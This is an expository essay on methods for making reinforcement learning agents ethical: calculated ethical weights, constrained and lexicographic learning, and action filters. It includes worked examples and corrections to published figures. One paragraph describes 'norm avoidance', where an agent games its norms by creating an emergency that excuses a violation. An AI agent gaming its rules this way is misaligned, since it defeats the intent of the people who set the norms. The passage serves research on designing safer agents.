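In 2021 Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar published ethical embedding, a general method for calculating the ethical weight, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. A peer-reviewed version, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, appeared the same year. The method works for any finite MDP that the designers fully know and in which fully ethical conduct is possible. It supports the strongest formal claim anyone has made for the reward approach, that every policy that maximises the combined reward is ethical.

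### From a moral value to a reward

The 2021 method takes the ethical reward as given. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, derive it from a definition of a moral value, which has two components:

- a finite set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges an action
- an evaluation function, which scores actions from −1 (strongly demotes the value) to 1 (strongly promotes it).

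Prohibited actions must have negative scores, obligatory actions must not, and the norms must not contradict one another. The scores are included because a list of norms alone would not distinguish neutral acts from supererogatory ones, which are good without being duties, such as giving to charity.

Their example is the Public Civility Game. An agent crossing a small grid on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but may hit another agent walking nearby, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The value here is civility, which consists of a norm against hitting the other agent, with a score of −1 for doing so, and a score of 1 for using the bin. Throwing the garbage aside is permitted if it hits nobody.

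The ethical reward for each step is then

e = max(0, score of the action) − number of norms violated

An agent violates a norm by doing something prohibited or failing to do something obligatory. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do not penalize acts that are blameworthy but permitted, because they did not want to restrict the agent's choices further.

By their definition, a policy is ethical if it never violates a norm and earns as much praise as any policy could. Praise is the expected discounted sum of the positive scores. The ethical-optimal policies are the ethical policies with the highest task return. In the game, an ethical-optimal agent gets to work as fast as it can while still binning the garbage.

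The evaluation function separates obligatory acts from those that are good but not required. However, the definition of an ethical policy requires the agent to do as much good as possible, so in practice both kinds of act become duties. An agent that throws the garbage harmlessly aside breaks no norm but still counts as unethical. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues concede that the definition may seem too restrictive, but argue that the guarantee requires it. They compare it to the assumption in game theory that rational agents always maximise their utility.

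### Calculating the smallest weight

Each policy has a task return, T, and an ethical value, E, which is the expected discounted sum of its ethical rewards. The agent maximises T + wE, where w is the ethical weight. Each policy can be plotted as a point on a graph, with T on the horizontal axis and E on the vertical axis. When w is close to zero, the best policy is the point furthest to the right. As w grows, the best policy moves up along the outer edge of the points. The policies that are best for some positive weight form the convex hull, and the designers can ignore the rest.

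The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the convex hull. An existing algorithm, Convex Hull Value Iteration, does this by dynamic programming, storing a set of value pairs for each state and action where the ordinary method stores a single number.
2. Find the two points on the hull with the highest ethical values. The top one is the ethical-optimal policy.
3. Solve for the weight at which these two points have the same sum T + wE. With any larger weight, the ethical-optimal policy is the only best one on the hull.

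As w rises, the optimal policy changes from each policy on the edge of the hull to its neighbour. The policy next to the top one is therefore the last to be optimal before the top one is, so the last step doesn't need the rest of the hull.

In the Public Civility Game, the agent receives 20 points for reaching its destination and loses one point for each step that doesn't reach it. The discount factor is 0.7. The hull contains three policies. The table gives their values, and their sums at four weights.

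| Policy | T | E | w = 2 | w = 6 | w = 7.1 | w = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.50 | 3.67 | 1.67 | 1.12 | −2.33 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0.12 | 1.67 | 2.15 | 2.28 | 3.11 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | 1.07 | 2.03 | 2.29 | 3.95 |

Under the Unethical policy, the agent throws the garbage immediately and hits the other agent half the time, since the other agent has a 50% chance of standing still on the first step. Under the Regimented policy, the agent never hits anyone, but the policy's ethical value is half that of the Ethical policy, which implies that the agent uses the bin in only half of its runs.

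The Unethical and Regimented policies tie when 4.67 − 0.5w = 1.43 + 0.12w, which gives w = 3.24/0.62, or about 5.2. The Regimented and Ethical policies tie when 1.43 + 0.12w = 0.59 + 0.24w, which gives w = 0.84/0.12 = 7. The weight must be greater than 7, and Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose 7.1. A designer who only wanted the agent not to hit anyone could use a weight of 5.3.

The ethical weight must exceed 7 to make up for the step the agent loses by using the bin. The values in the table fit a game in which the Regimented agent skips the bin and reaches its destination on the fifth step, while the Ethical agent uses the bin on the fifth step and arrives on the sixth. From the fifth step onwards, the Regimented agent gets 20 points. The Ethical agent gets w − 1 for that step and a discounted 0.7 × 20 = 14 for arriving one step later. Its total, w + 13, exceeds 20 only if w is greater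 than 7. If arriving were worth 200 points, the weight would have to exceed 61, so designers have to repeat the calculation whenever they change the reward scale or the discount factor.

### Why a large enough weight exists

The proof depends on the number of policies being finite. In a finite MDP, at least one best policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies. Each unethical one has a lower ethical value than the ethical-optimal policy. If it doesn't have a higher task return either, it loses at every positive weight. If it does, it loses once w exceeds

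(its extra task return) / (its shortfall in ethical value)

and it falls further behind as w grows. A finite list of such thresholds has a largest member, and any weight above that is enough. In the game, the threshold for the Unethical policy against the Ethical one is 4.08/0.74, or about 5.5, and the threshold for the Regimented policy is 7.

With infinitely many policies, there may be no largest threshold. Suppose an agent can drop any amount of litter x between 0 and 1, which saves it √x points of effort and lowers its ethical value by x. With an ethical weight of w, it maximises √x − wx by dropping 1/(4w²). At a weight of 10 it drops 0.0025, and no finite weight makes it stop. The theorem therefore does not cover a robot that can choose any steering angle or any amount of force, unless its designers restrict it to a finite set of commands.

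The weight needed in a finite problem can also be very large. If the shortcut injured someone only once in a million runs, its value would be 10 − w/1,000,000, and the agent would take the detour only if w were greater than a million.

### What the designers must assume

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that at least one ethical policy exists, on the principle that "ought implies can". The assumption is stronger than it looks, because a single policy must break no norms and earn as much praise as any other policy, including those that do break norms. Suppose that the shortcut still injures one person but also leads past two others whom the agent can help, for one point of praise each. Then no policy meets both requirements. Ignoring discounting, the shortcut has an ethical value of 2 − 1 = 1 and the detour has 0, so a larger ethical weight would only strengthen the agent's preference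 for the route that injures someone.

The 2021 paper divides the ethical reward into penalties and praise so that an agent will not pursue praise while disregarding norms. But the division cannot prevent this once designers add the two together. The protection comes from the assumption that an ethical policy exists, which designers have to check for each problem.

Requiring zero expected violations may also be too strict where outcomes are uncertain. If every car journey carries some risk of hitting a pedestrian, the only policy that qualifies may be to stay parked. The 2021 definition is more lenient than the 2022 one because it requires only the best record that any policy can achieve. Where every available route injures somebody, the 2021 definition can still favour the route with the fewest injuries, but under the 2022 definition no policy is ethical and the theorem does not apply.

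The definition of a moral value rules out conflicts between norms. To justify this, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that in a true dilemma there are good arguments for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. That may be right for evenly balanced dilemmas, but norms can also conflict when one clearly matters more, as when an agent can only keep an appointment by leaving an injured person behind. Breaking either norm carries the same one-point penalty, so the reward does not reflect this difference.

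The designers must also know every transition probability to compute the hull, which removes much of the reason for using a model-free method such as Q-learning. By the time they have found the weight, they have also found the ethical-optimal policy, and they could simply program the agent to follow it.

The best answer to this objection is that the designers may not control the agent. *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment* (Rodríguez Soto, 2023) presents the method as mechanism design, the study of how to set rules and incentives so that self-interested agents produce a desired result. The designers control the rewards, and the agent learns from them with its own algorithm. This description fits an organisation that sets rewards for other people's agents better than it fits a company training its own robot. Designers might also calculate the weight in a simplified model and use it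 in the real environment, but the theorem would then cover only the simplified model.

Even with all these assumptions, the guarantee depends on the quality of the norms. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, identifies a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent games the norms it is supposed to follow, for example by creating a situation in which a norm no longer applies. If a norm forbids speeding except in an emergency, an agent that causes an emergency and then speeds has not violated that norm. Unless another norm covers what the agent did, its normative penalty is zero, and its policy can count as ethical however large the ethical weight is.

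### How narrowly the ethical policy wins

The theorem identifies the best policy, but the agent still has to learn it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent in the Public Civility Game with a step size α of 0.8, a discount factor of 0.7 and epsilon-greedy exploration. After 5,000 iterations it had learned to take the garbage to the bin on its way to work. Its returns settled at those of the Ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

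The 2022 paper incorrectly gives the weight in this run as 0.71 and the final ethical value as 2.4, although its own derivation gives 7.1 and 0.24. With that paper's rewards, a weight of 0.71 would make the Unethical policy the best one, by about 4.3 to 0.8. Both figures are probably left over from the 2021 version, where they are correct because the agent gained 10 points for using the bin and lost 10 for hitting the other agent. Multiplying the ethical rewards by ten and dividing the weight by ten leaves the combined reward unchanged, so the errors don't affect the result.

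A third slip, which matters more for learning, is that the 2022 paper describes the environment as deterministic and concludes that the step size is not significant. In fact, the other agent's first move is random. With a weight of 7.1, throwing the garbage immediately is worth 4.67 if it misses and −2.43 if it hits. Once the later Q-table entries have settled, a single miss with α = 0.8 would raise the entry for throwing to at least 0.8 × 4.67 − 0.2 × 2.43, or about 3.25. That is more than the 2.29 for the ethical route, so the agent would keep throwing garbage until it hit someone. The reported returns settled anyway, perhaps because the agent had largely stopped exploring by then.

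The Ethical policy also wins by very little. At a weight of 7.1 its sum is 2.294, and that of the Regimented policy is 2.282, a difference of 0.012. In general the gap is

0.12 × (w − 7)

This is the gap at the start of the game. The agent makes the choice later, when rewards are discounted less and it knows where the other agent is, but even then the gap is at most 0.1 in a game where the goal is worth 20. An agent that overestimated the task reward it would lose by using the bin by 1.5% would choose the Regimented policy, which in this game means leaving some garbage on the ground. In the shortcut example with a weight of 1.1, where the gap is also 0.1, a similar error would lead the agent to injure someone.

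A larger weight widens the gap. At a weight of 14, the gap is 0.84, and the agent would have to double its estimate of the task reward it gives up, or halve its estimate of the ethical benefit, before it chose wrongly. The same policy is optimal at every weight above 7, so in theory the designers lose nothing by choosing a larger weight.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weight because they want to keep the agent's environment as close as possible to the original. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the aim as interfering with the agent's learning as little as possible. Keeping the weight small makes some sense, since a very large weight magnifies errors in the ethical estimates and can make the task rewards so small by comparison that a neural network has trouble learning the task. But a weight just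 above the threshold leaves almost no room for error, so designers would do better to treat the calculated weight as a minimum.

### Several values and several agents

Most people hold more than one moral value and care about some more than others. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends the embedding to a ranked list of values. It treats the agent's own task as a value called achievement, which can take any place on the list except the top. A policy is ethical if it is best under the lexicographic ordering of these values.

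They prove that in a finite MDP a single set of positive weights can reproduce any such ranking. The proof adds one value at a time. At each stage it combines the lower-ranked values into one reward and finds a weight for the new value by the threshold argument above. They calculate the weights by linear programming, which minimises the ethical policy's weighted return while keeping it higher than that of every other policy on the hull. The weights need not be far apart. In one example with three values, weights of 100, 10 and 1 in order of rank select the right action, but so do 4, 3 and 1.

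The main test is a simulated car that has to reach a destination while avoiding pedestrians and bumpy ground. Safety ranks above comfort, and comfort above achievement. The car receives 14 points for arriving and loses 1 for each step before that. Hitting a pedestrian takes 10 points off the safety reward, and driving over a bump takes 10 off the comfort reward. The method gives weights of 0.75 and 0.55 to the two higher-ranked values and 1 to achievement. The lowest-ranked value therefore has the highest weight, so the weights don't measure moral importance. The ethical weights can be this small because a 10-point penalty is already large compared with the task rewards.

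A tabular Q-learning agent learned to reach the destination without hitting pedestrians or bumps. Its task return was 6, compared with 10 for the task-only policy.

The calculation time rises steeply with the number of values. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues timed the calculation on artificial grids with one dimension per value. With seven cells along each dimension, it took about 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and nearly 5 hours for seven. Part of the increase comes from the larger grids, because each added value also multiplies the number of states by seven. Almost all of the time goes into computing the hull. If a society changed the order of its values, the designers could reuse the hull and recalculate the weights in a fraction of a second.

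A journal version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), reports that the car's ethical behaviour depends on how the values are ranked. Designers must therefore choose the ranking carefully, because the method will produce weights for a bad one just as readily. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025) propose using multi-objective methods to design protocols that fit an organisation's values and to train its members to respect them. Rodríguez Soto also used the embedding for a conversational agent that carries out surveys inside a game. With simulated users, the agent learned to ask its questions respectfully while getting as much information as it could.

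None of these extensions helps designers decide what the norms and scores should be. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that many researchers encode ethics as an extra reward alongside the task reward. It recommends that researchers take it as established that multi-objective and constrained methods can produce much ethical behaviour, and concentrate on how to represent ethics in the objectives and constraints. The embedding supports that advice, because once the ethical reward is fixed, designers can calculate the weight for a small, fully known problem by arithmetic.

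The ethical weight is harder to calculate when several agents learn at once. The Public Civility Game originally had two learning agents, in a 2020 paper that specified ethical rewards but had no method for calculating their weight. The 2022 version gives the second agent a fixed routine, which makes the problem an ordinary MDP. If the second agent could learn, it might keep out of the way, so that throwing the garbage violated nothing, or walk into the garbage's path every time, so that every throw hit it. The ethical value of a policy, and therefore the weight, would depend on what the second agent had learned. Later work by the same group extends the embedding to several learners, for which the target is an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone.

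## Treating ethics as a limit or a higher priority

An ethical weight determines how much task reward would make up for a violation. Designers can raise the weight until no task reward available in the problem would be enough, but many people would object to allowing such a trade-off at all. They see "injure nobody" as a limit on how the agent may pursue its task, or as a concern that comes before the task.

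*Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2018) uses this objection to argue for a different agent design. The ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks that researchers have proposed for constraining AI systems all require an agent to consider several factors that may conflict. Designers can express each framework as a utility function, which scores outcomes by how desirable they are, but problems arise when they combine the factors into one number and have the agent maximise its average. The paper proposes keeping a separate value for each factor and letting the agent choose by some rule other than a weighted sum. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar case about intelligence in general, disputing the hypothesis that maximising a single reward is enough to produce it.

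A weighted sum can fail to select a reasonable compromise, whatever the weight. Suppose a delivery robot can take one of three roads past a hospital at night. The fast road earns 10 points and wakes ten patients, the middle road earns 4 points and wakes five, and the slow road earns nothing and wakes nobody. If each woken patient subtracts w points, the fast road beats the middle road whenever w is below 1.2, and the slow road beats the middle road whenever w is above 0.8. These ranges cover every weight, so the middle road is never selected. Yet it is the right choice if the hospital accepts at most five woken patients a night.

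The hospital's limit applies to each night, so the robot can't meet it by tossing a coin between the fast road and the slow one. On average it would earn 5 points and wake five patients, which is better than the middle road, but it would wake ten patients on half the nights.

The argument is weaker when designers want ethics to have strict priority. The slow road is optimal at any weight above 1, and if a finite MDP has an ethical policy, there is always a weight at which the ethical-optimal policy maximizes the weighted sum. Many researchers who work with several objectives eventually combine them in a weighted sum. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* lists 13 multi-objective studies of ethical agents published before January 2024, and 3 that used constrained or safe reinforcement learning. The 13 include work on ethical embedding, which uses separate objectives to find the weight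 and then trains the agent on the weighted sum.

### A budget for violations

A constrained MDP adds a second number to every step, the cost c. In the shortcut example, c is 1 if the agent injures someone and 0 otherwise. The agent's problem is to

maximise the expected task return, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

where d is the budget. Suppose the designers allow 0.5 injuries per episode. An agent that takes the shortcut with probability p has a task value of 10p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + p, and it causes p injuries per episode. The best it can do is to take the shortcut half the time, for a value of 9.5. If it always took the shortcut it would break the budget, and if it always took the detour its value would be only 9. An ordinary finite MDP always has a deterministic best policy, but in a constrained MDP the best policy may have to choose at random.

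The usual way to solve such problems is the Lagrangian method. The agent learns from the reward r − λc, where λ (lambda) is a penalty that changes during training. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm applies the update

λ ← λ + η(C − d)

without letting λ fall below zero. Here C is the average number of violations per episode in the batch and η (eta) is a step size. The penalty rises while violations exceed the budget and falls while they are under it.

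λ does the same job as the ethical weight, but designers no longer have to calculate it. They choose how many violations to accept, and the algorithm searches for the price that produces that number. It needs no transition probabilities, and it adapts to the scale of the task reward. If the goal were worth 100 instead of 10, λ would climb towards 10 instead of 1.

### Why a greedy agent switches back and forth

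With the penalty, a greedy Q-learning agent always takes the shortcut when λ is below 1 and always takes the detour when λ is above 1. The two routes tie when λ is exactly 1, and only the agent's way of breaking that tie could make it take the shortcut half the time.

Suppose η is 0.3, λ starts at 0, and the agent doesn't explore and fully relearns its Q-values between updates to λ. Then λ rises by 0.15 after each batch until it passes 1.

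| λ during the batch | Route | Injuries per episode | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Shortcut | 1 | +0.15 |
| 0.90 | Shortcut | 1 | +0.15 |
| 1.05 | Detour | 0 | −0.15 |
| 0.90 | Shortcut | 1 | +0.15 |
| 1.05 | Detour | 0 | −0.15 |

From then on the agent alternates between the two routes. It meets the budget on average over training, but its policy at any one time either exceeds the budget or leaves it unused. The final policy therefore depends on when the designers stop training. A smaller η would narrow the swings in λ, but the agent would still switch routes completely each time λ crossed 1. If λ changes faster than the agent can relearn its Q-values, the swings get wider, because the agent keeps taking the shortcut for a while after λ has passed 1.

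One remedy is to save the policies from successive batches and pick one at random at the start of each episode. In the example, a coin toss between the two saved policies gives exactly 0.5 injuries and a value of 9.5. Another is to have the agent turn its Q-values into probabilities, so that it chooses actions with similar values about equally often. At λ = 1 it would then take each route half the time, and λ could settle there. For a budget of 0.1, λ would settle a little higher, at about 1.22 if the agent used the softmax formula with a temperature of 0.1. However, the agent would also act at random in other states where two actions have similar values, even if the budget doesn't require it. PPO, which adjusts probabilities directly, can also represent a policy that takes the shortcut half the time.

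### What an average budget permits

Under the budget of 0.5, the best policy injures someone in every second episode on average. Nobody would write a rule against injuring people that allows this. The Lagrangian method also lowers the penalty whenever the agent causes fewer injuries than the budget allows. As long as injuries bring extra reward, this pushes the agent to use up the budget.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, argue that an average is the right target for resources such as electricity or bandwidth, where using less at one time makes up for using more at another. They argue that ethical harms are different, because good conduct in one episode does not help someone injured in another. In their experiments, which used PPO, a Lagrangian agent met its budget on average but exceeded it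 in some episodes.

Setting the budget to zero comes closer to a prohibition. λ can then rise but never fall. In the shortcut example, it rises above 1 and stays there because the detour injures nobody, so the method finds a sufficient ethical weight by trial and error. But an agent that explores will still take the shortcut occasionally, and each injury raises λ further. If every available policy carries some risk, λ never settles. Singh and colleagues cap λ, but an agent whose λ stays at the cap again has a fixed weight.

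### Why separate Q-tables cannot be added

Every time λ changes, the agent has to relearn the values of r − λc. To avoid this, a designer might keep separate tables for the task and for ethics and train each by ordinary Q-learning. The agent would then combine the tables only when choosing an action, but the result can be badly wrong.

Suppose action x leads to a state where the agent must choose between 10 points of task reward and 10 points of ethical reward. Action y gives 6 points of each. The two kinds of reward count equally, and there is no discounting.

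| Action | Task table | Ethical table | Sum of the tables | Most the agent can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| y | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

The agent chooses x because the sum is 20, and then receives 10. The value of x in the task table is calculated as if the agent will take the task reward next, and its value in the ethical table as if the agent will take the ethical reward. Each value is correct by itself, but the agent can take only one of the rewards. Adding the tables therefore overestimates the value of actions that lead to a conflict between ethics and the task, which biases the agent towards dilemmas it could have avoided.

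Ordinary Q-learning on the summed reward doesn't have this problem, since it uses a single table with values based on only one choice after x. It gives x a value of 10 and y a value of 12. Designers who want to keep two tables must update both with the same next action, such as the one with the highest combined value. Both tables are then based on the same future behaviour, so adding their values gives the combined value of that behaviour.

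### Ethics first, then the task

Designers who don't want to specify an acceptable number of violations can rank the objectives instead. The idea is older than Q-learning. *Multiobjective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015) traces it to Mitten (1974) and Sobel (1975), who ranked objectives in dynamic programming.

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári's *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998) brought the idea of ranking objectives by priority into reinforcement learning, with the example of a hungry donkey standing midway between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, somebody may steal the food from the other. The donkey cannot bear to lose either, so it stays where it is and starves. Gábor and colleagues propose that it should lose as little food to thieves as it can while eating enough to survive. They cap the value of eating at the amount needed for survival,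 so that all policies that provide enough food tie, and the donkey chooses the one with the fewest thefts. Without the cap, thefts would matter only in choosing among the policies that were best for eating, and there might be only one of those.

An ethical version puts the ethical reward first and the task second. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a general algorithm for any number of ranked objectives. With two objectives, their lexicographic Q-learning works as follows:

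1. The agent updates its ethical table by the usual rule, using only the ethical reward.
2. In the new state, it keeps the actions whose ethical Q-values are within a tolerance τ (tau) of the highest one.
3. It updates its task table with the task reward, but takes the maximum over the remaining actions only.
4. To choose its own next action, it narrows down the options in the same way and takes one whose task value is within τ of the highest that remains. It also explores at random with a probability that shrinks over time.

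The 1998 algorithm is the special case in which τ is zero.

In the shortcut example, the ethical table has −1 for the shortcut and 0 for the detour. With a tolerance of 0.1, only the detour remains, and the agent takes it even if the goal is worth a million points. Step 3 also avoids the error of adding separate tables. In the example with x and y, the agent prefers x because its ethical value is 10 and y's is 6. After x, only the ethical option remains, so the task table gives x a value of 0 instead of 10. The agent gives up 6 points of task reward to gain 4 points of ethical reward, whereas an agent maximizing an equally weighted sum would choose y.

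The agent needs a tolerance because it works with estimates. Two harmless routes should have the same ethical value, but their estimates will usually differ slightly during learning. Without a tolerance, the agent would choose between them based on this random error and ignore the task.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under conditions much like those of the 1992 theorem. The tolerance must also be positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the Q-values of any two actions in the same state. They presumably mean the smallest nonzero difference, because the literal condition rules out ties, and a lower-ranked objective has an effect only when actions tie. Designers can rarely know this difference in advance. Skalse and colleagues suggest reducing the tolerance slowly towards zero during training. If it shrinks faster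 than the estimates improve, the agent may discard actions that are tied for best.

### How small tolerances add up

If the tolerance is too large, the agent can lose up to

τ / (1 − γ)

of its ethical value. This bound, which Skalse and colleagues prove, can be much larger than τ itself. Suppose a warehouse robot can save time at every step by taking a 10% risk of injuring someone. The ethical table assumes that the robot will act as well as possible from the next step onwards, so the risk appears as a single lapse with a value of −0.1. With a tolerance of 0.1, the robot may take it. But it faces the same choice at the next step and takes the risk again. With γ = 0.9, the total loss is 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, the equivalent of a certain injury now. With γ = 0.99, it is 10.

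Designers can set the tolerance based on the total loss they would accept. To keep that loss below 0.1 with γ = 0.99, they would need a tolerance below 0.001, which may well be smaller than the errors in the agent's estimates.

The bound covers only the two highest-ranked objectives. Suppose the ranking is safety, then privacy, then the task. The tolerance may allow an action that is slightly worse for safety but better for privacy than any action available under the strict ranking. The agent then chooses that action for its privacy value, with no bound on how much task value is lost.

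Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms, which put safety first, with three constrained methods in environments with a task reward and a safety cost, training each algorithm ten times. One of their agents combined lexicographic Q-learning with a neural network. In a task where a cart balances a pole without leaving a safe area, it was among the safer agents and collected the most reward of that group, about as much as an ordinary deep Q-learning agent. In a large grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent 10% of the time, it was the safest agent but collected no reward. An agent that always puts safety first has no reason to approach the goal if every route there adds some risk. Two lexicographic agents that adjusted their policies directly, one of them based on PPO, were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned the most reward.

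In the third environment, a car had to cross a busy junction. No algorithm learned to avoid collisions. They all crashed about as often as an agent acting at random, but learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the agent makes progress on the second objective when the first is too hard. That is reasonable in a game, but designers of a real car would probably want it to stop driving if it couldn't learn to avoid collisions.

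The method scales well with the number of objectives. In randomly generated problems with 256 or 512 states, learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards. By contrast, the time Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues needed to calculate ethical weights rose from seconds to hours as they added values.

### Thresholds when outcomes are random

Cutting off a value at "good enough" can mislead an agent when chance affects the outcome. Suppose the donkey needs 5 units of food and one action brings 10 or 0 depending on a coin toss. The average is 5, which meets the requirement. But if the algorithm cuts off the value at 5 in each later state, it averages 5 and 0 and gets 2.5. Gábor and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation gives only a lower bound. A policy that passes the test therefore meets the requirement on average, but the agent may reject others that also meet it.

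An algorithm can avoid this by storing the full values and applying the threshold only when the agent compares actions. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) identified a problem with this approach in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. When transitions are random, the algorithm may miss the best policy and may even settle on a dominated one, meaning that another policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

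A delivery robot, for example, has to make a round trip. On each leg it can drive fast, with a 10% chance of injuring someone, or slowly, with no risk. It should finish as quickly as possible while keeping expected injuries to at most 0.1 per round trip.

| Way out | Way back | Minutes | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 2 + 5 = 7 | 0.2 |
| Fast | Slow | 2 + 7 = 9 | 0.1 |
| Slow | Fast | 10 + 5 = 15 | 0.1 |
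| Slow | Slow | 10 + 7 = 17 | 0 |

The best policy is to drive fast on the way out and slowly on the way back. But when the robot is about to return, its ethical table covers only the rest of the trip. Driving fast on the way back has an expected 0.1 injuries, which is within the limit, so the robot learns to do that. Driving fast on the way out as well would then bring the total to 0.2, which exceeds the limit, so it learns to drive slowly there. The trip takes 15 minutes, while the best policy would take 9 with the same risk.

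Adding a record of past injuries to the state doesn't solve this. After driving fast on the way out, the robot has usually injured nobody, so its record is clean and it drives fast on the way back too. The expected total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, still above the limit. To choose correctly, the robot would need to count the risk it took, but the record contains only what happened. If driving fast did a fixed 0.1 units of damage every time, the record would be enough. Such records also have a practical drawback, which *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) states in its title. The agent must keep receiving reward signals while in use to keep the record up to date.

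A plain weighted sum solves this problem. Driving fast saves 8 minutes on the way out and only 2 on the way back, for the same risk, so any penalty between 20 and 80 minutes per injury makes the robot drive fast on the way out and slowly on the way back. The weighted sum could not select the middle road past the hospital, but here, because it applies the same penalty per injury on both legs, it finds the best policy and the threshold does not.

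### Turning a priority into a limit

Skalse and colleagues say that ranking two rewards is qualitatively different from maximising one subject to a constraint on the other, and that the two will not generally produce the same policy. This is true if the designers choose the limit in advance. With a limit of 0.5 injuries, the constrained agent takes the shortcut half the time, while the agent that ranks avoiding injuries first never takes it.

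But a constrained MDP can express the ranking if the designers solve two problems. They first find the best ethical value that any policy can achieve, ignoring the task. Then they set that value as the limit and maximise the task reward. The policies that meet this limit are exactly those that are best on ethics, and the agent picks the one among them that is best at the task, as a lexicographic ordering requires. In the shortcut example, the lowest achievable number of injuries is zero, so the limit is zero and the agent takes the detour.

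Skalse and colleagues use this construction in the algorithms that adjust the policy directly. These optimise the first objective, then optimise the second, using a Lagrangian penalty to hold the first at the level it has reached. The algorithms run both steps at once, but adjust the policy more slowly for the second objective. The theory behind the penalty requires that some policy do better than the limit, which is impossible if the limit is set at the best achievable level. Skalse and colleagues therefore relax the limit by a small amount that shrinks to zero during training.

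Treating ethics as a limit requires designers to choose the limit in advance, and it may be impossible to meet. If every route injures at least one person, no policy can meet a limit of zero injuries, and the Lagrangian penalty keeps rising indefinitely. An agent that puts minimizing injuries ahead of its other goals needs no limit and takes the route that injures the fewest people.

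## Filtering the actions the agent may choose

Weights, budgets and priorities all change which policy counts as best. Designers can instead leave the task reward unchanged and enforce the prohibition with an action filter, which removes "shortcut" from the options before the agent chooses.

A correct filter works from the first step of training because it doesn't depend on anything the agent has learned. An agent that learns from penalties, including Lagrangian ones, has to injure people before it learns that injuries are penalized. The scale of the reward doesn't affect the filter either, which excludes "shortcut" whether the goal is worth 10 points or a million. Designers can read and check the rule that generates the list of allowed actions much more easily than a table of a million Q-values or a neural network. If the rule changes, they can replace the filter and keep the trained agent.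 Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) add in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* that a learning algorithm may be very complex while the safety rules it must obey are simple enough to enforce separately.

### Hard and soft filters

With a hard filter, the agent takes the permitted action with the highest Q-value. With a soft filter, it subtracts a penalty k from the Q-value of every suspect action, then takes the action with the highest resulting score. Suppose the agent can take a suspect shortcut with a Q-value of 10 or an unpenalized detour with a Q-value of 9. If k is 2, the shortcut's score falls to 8 and the agent takes the detour.

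A soft filter has the same problem as the ethical weight, because the penalty it needs depends on the scale of the task reward. If the penalty applies only when the agent chooses an action, Q-learning does not pass it back to earlier actions, so the filter also lacks an advantage of the ethical weight.

Soft filters are useful when the filter may be wrong. If it mistakenly flags the only sensible action, a large enough difference in Q-values can outweigh the penalty. When every action is flagged, a hard filter leaves the agent with no action to choose, while a soft filter penalizes all actions equally, so the agent takes whichever is best for its task, which may not be the least harmful.

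### Why the filter must also enter the update

Suppose Start has another action, "lobby", which gives no immediate reward and leads to a room where the agent can end the episode with either a forbidden act, for a reward of 12, or a permitted act, for a reward of 1. The designers train the agent without a filter, then add a hard one.

| Action at Start | Q-value learned without the filter | Q-value learned with the filter | Return once the filter is on |
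|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | – | forbidden |
| Detour | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Lobby | 10.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The unfiltered agent values "lobby" at 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 because it expects to commit the forbidden act in the room. The filter permits "lobby" because it harms nobody, so the agent goes there instead of taking the detour. In the room, the filter blocks the forbidden act. The agent breaks no rule, but it collects only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, a tenth of what the detour would have brought.

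*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) uses an example with the same structure to prove that filtering after learning may miss the best permitted policy. To correct this, the agent computes the new estimate in the Q-learning update, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), by taking the maximum over only the permitted actions in s′. The value of the room then falls to 1, the value of "lobby" falls to 0.9, and the agent takes the detour.

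Q-learning with filtered actions is ordinary Q-learning in a smaller MDP from which the designers have removed the forbidden actions. The 1992 convergence theorem therefore applies, provided that the filter depends only on the current state and action and leaves at least one action in every state. For convergence, the agent has to try only the permitted actions, each of them infinitely often.

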